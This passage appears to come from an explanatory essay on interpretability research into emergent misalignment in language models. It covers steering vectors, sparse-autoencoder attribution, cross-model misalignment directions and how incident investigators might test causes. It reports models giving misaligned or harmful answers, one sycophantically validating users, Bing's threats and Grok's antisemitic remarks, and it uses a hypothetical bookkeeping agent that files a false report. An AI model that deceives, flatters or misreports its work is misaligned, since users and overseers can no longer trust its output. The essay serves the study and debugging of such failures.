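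The 62 percent for Gemma 3 is nearly twice the highest rate that training produced, so it shows the effect of a large push and can't measure how much the feature contributed to the trained model's failures. Vetter and colleagues also found no correlation between how much training had increased a feature and how strongly steering with it caused misalignment. A feature's ability to cause misalignment didn't predict its ability to remove it, either. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that induced the most misalignment failed to repair the trained models across all three fields. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) screens features for both effects by pushing the original model in the direction training moved each feature and pushing the trained model in the opposite direction.

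The evidence is weaker for the claim that misaligned models share one direction. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2025 that models trained on different bad datasets develop very similar misalignment directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to more kinds of data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, in line with the earlier result, but those from medical advice and insecure code averaged −0.04. In a Qwen model, rewriting the medical advice as code with the same content produced a direction whose cosine with the original direction was only 0.46.

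They then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without any removal, it gave misaligned but coherent answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.3 percent, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3 percent. Garbled text can't explain the rise, because only coherent answers count. Removing random directions too would help show whether the rise is specific to the insecure-code direction. Either way, trying to repair this model with the other model's direction would have made the problem worse.

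The same failure can thus have different internal causes depending on the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues also found that a trained model misbehaved more on prompts whose activations in the original model were closer to the training data. The rank correlation between that distance and judged evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 in the original models. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that activations recorded before training could predict how misaligned the answers to particular prompts would be afterward.

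Researchers who choose the training data themselves can still be wrong about which part of it matters. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated good and bad financial advice while training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. At first, only 40 examples of good advice seemed to make a misaligned model behave well again, and the model then resisted further training on bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the quick recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. They also found that a sudden turn in the trained weights, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment, didn't consistently track behavior.

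Other 2026 work uses steering to repair misaligned models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a Llama 3.3 70B model whose rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 percent after training on risky financial advice. Steering with an honesty vector from the original model reduced that rate, but it also raised the model's score on an honesty test above the original's. The steering must therefore have done more than reverse the training, so the improvement is only weak evidence that the training caused misalignment by reducing honesty.

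### Developers debugging their own models

Vetter and colleagues' results suggest that investigators should look for directions that both influence the failure and were actually displaced when it happened. OpenAI researchers had already proposed a way to combine the two. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from a prompt to which one model sometimes responds badly and sometimes well. For a bad response, let L be its log-loss (minus its log-probability), let g be the gradient of L with respect to the activation a at a token, and let ā be the average activation over many prompts. The attribution of a direction d is

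δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The attribution is the slope times the natural displacement, which is approximately how much L would rise if the projection on d returned to its average. The natural-dose prediction uses the same product, here applied to a single response. Suppose a push of one unit along the concealment direction lowers the loss on a false report by 0.1, and the activation lies 5 units above average. The attribution is 0.5, so returning the projection to its average would make that report about 1.6 times less likely. If another direction has a slope of 0.4 but the projection on it is at its average, its attribution is zero, although it would look four times as powerful in a steering sweep.

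Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over tokens and subtract the average for a good response to the same prompt. They distinguish features that "could maximally cause" a response, which the gradient alone would find, from those that "did maximally cause" it. The approximation requires the gradient to stay roughly constant between the actual and average values, and they acknowledge that it can be poor where the response saturates.

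They applied the method to two models with known problems. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and the other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs in an undesirable way. They used 35 pairs of bad and good responses from the first and 148 from the second. For each model, they steered with the 100 features with the largest difference in attribution and with the 100 whose activity differed most from a well-behaved model's. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behavior, and the average change was larger. They also plotted the typical range of effects from random features.

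The same feature ranked first by attribution for both problems. The words most associated with it include "outrage" and "unacceptable", and the researchers call it the "provocative" feature. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent, more than any other feature they tested. It is surprising for one feature to underlie both plotting harm and agreeing too readily. The feature may be part of both failures, or it may be a general way to make the model say extreme things. The steering results fit either explanation, because steering again tests only what the feature could cause. Its high attribution in actual bad responses is better evidence that it contributed to them.

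This is close to what an incident investigator would do, since finding the candidates takes only one model and some recorded responses. The researchers still used a separate well-behaved model to test whether steering could induce the behavior, and they don't state that either of the misbehaving models was deployed. Anthropic wasn't trying to explain a particular failure either when it steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 against test awareness.

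### What an incident investigator lacks

Wang and colleagues call their study "a relatively straightforward auditing scenario". They already knew what the misbehavior was and had prompts that elicited it. It appeared without much sampling, and a grader could easily detect it. The training was brief and narrow, so misalignment was likely to be one of the most noticeable changes inside the model. When a deployed model fails, its training has usually been long and varied, and nobody knows which part of it, if any, led to the failure.

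Part of the method works without prepared prompts. When the researchers compared activations on the training data alone, the toxic persona feature and the three main sarcasm features were all among the 100 features whose activations had increased most. A developer who suspects that a recent round of training caused a failure could therefore list candidate features before finding a way to reproduce the failure. The developer would still need to reproduce it, or at least have a record of it, to test whether any candidate was responsible.

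Testing a particular incident requires the exact version of the model involved. OpenAI's researchers reduced a misaligned GPT-4o's measured misalignment to zero by training it on 120 examples of secure code. A developer who quickly retrains a model after an incident may remove the behavior investigators need to study, so the developer should keep a copy of the old weights. The recovery could depend partly on superficial features of the data, as it did in Rao and colleagues' experiments, but the model's behavior would still have changed.

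The system prompt and the transcript matter for similar reasons. Anthropic found that system prompts encouraging or discouraging a trait changed the projection on that trait's persona vector before the model began to answer. Rerunning the incident under a different system prompt would therefore start the model at a different dose. Li, Dai and colleagues added a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, making 200 versions of each. The average evilness of a model's answers varied between versions of a question by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. Some of this variation is chance, because each average comes from only 30 answers. A misalignment direction extracted in the usual way predicted the changes well in one model, with a correlation of 0.69, but poorly in the other two, at 0.34 and −0.06. An investigator who paraphrases a lost prompt might therefore get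 a different failure rate, and the change may have little to do with the suspected direction.

Only the developer may be able to run these tests on a deployed model, because outside investigators who can only send it messages can't read its activations or add a vector to them. Anthropic introduces persona vectors with two well-known failures in deployed chatbots, the threats made by Microsoft's Bing in 2023 and the antisemitic comments of xAI's Grok, but it tested the vectors on two small open models instead. An open model that fails in a similar way is an uncertain substitute, since even the four open models that Vetter and colleagues trained on the same data differed in which features caused misalignment and how strongly.

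Rare failures are also hard to sweep because they need so many runs. Investigators with the weights and the full transcript can avoid some of these runs by feeding the transcript back into the model and calculating the exact probability of the false report, then calculating it again with the projection on the concealment direction set to its value in normal runs. If the log-probability falls from −40 to −42, for example, the report has become about 7 times less likely. They should do the same for an honest report written at the same point. If the honest report also becomes 7 times less likely, the edit has probably damaged the model's predictions in general. If its probability doesn't change, the direction favored the false report in that run.

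Even this calculation covers only one wording of the report. When the probability of the recorded wording falls, the combined probability of other wordings of the same false claim could rise. Investigators can reduce this problem by scoring several false and several honest versions of the report.

The direction may also come from the wrong kind of text. When real failures are few, investigators are likely to have a language model write examples of the behavior. Nearly all the training experiments on emergent misalignment also rely on text written by language models, and the source of the text seems to affect the results. Vetter and colleagues found web documents, many about villains and domination, that strongly activated the misalignment features. Training on lightly edited versions of these documents raised misalignment to at most 4.6 percent, and 32 percent of the answers in that case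 were incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs from the same documents, training on them raised misalignment to 10.4 percent, with under 10 percent of answers incoherent. The researchers can't yet tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model's phrasing caused the difference.

A concealment direction built from invented stories about dishonest accountants could therefore steer the bookkeeping agent very well and still have little to do with its false report. Investigators can check for this before running a sweep. If the projection on the direction is no higher in the recorded failing run than in normal runs on the same invoices, the direction is unlikely to have raised the chance of that report, even if the sweep later produces a steep dose-response curve.
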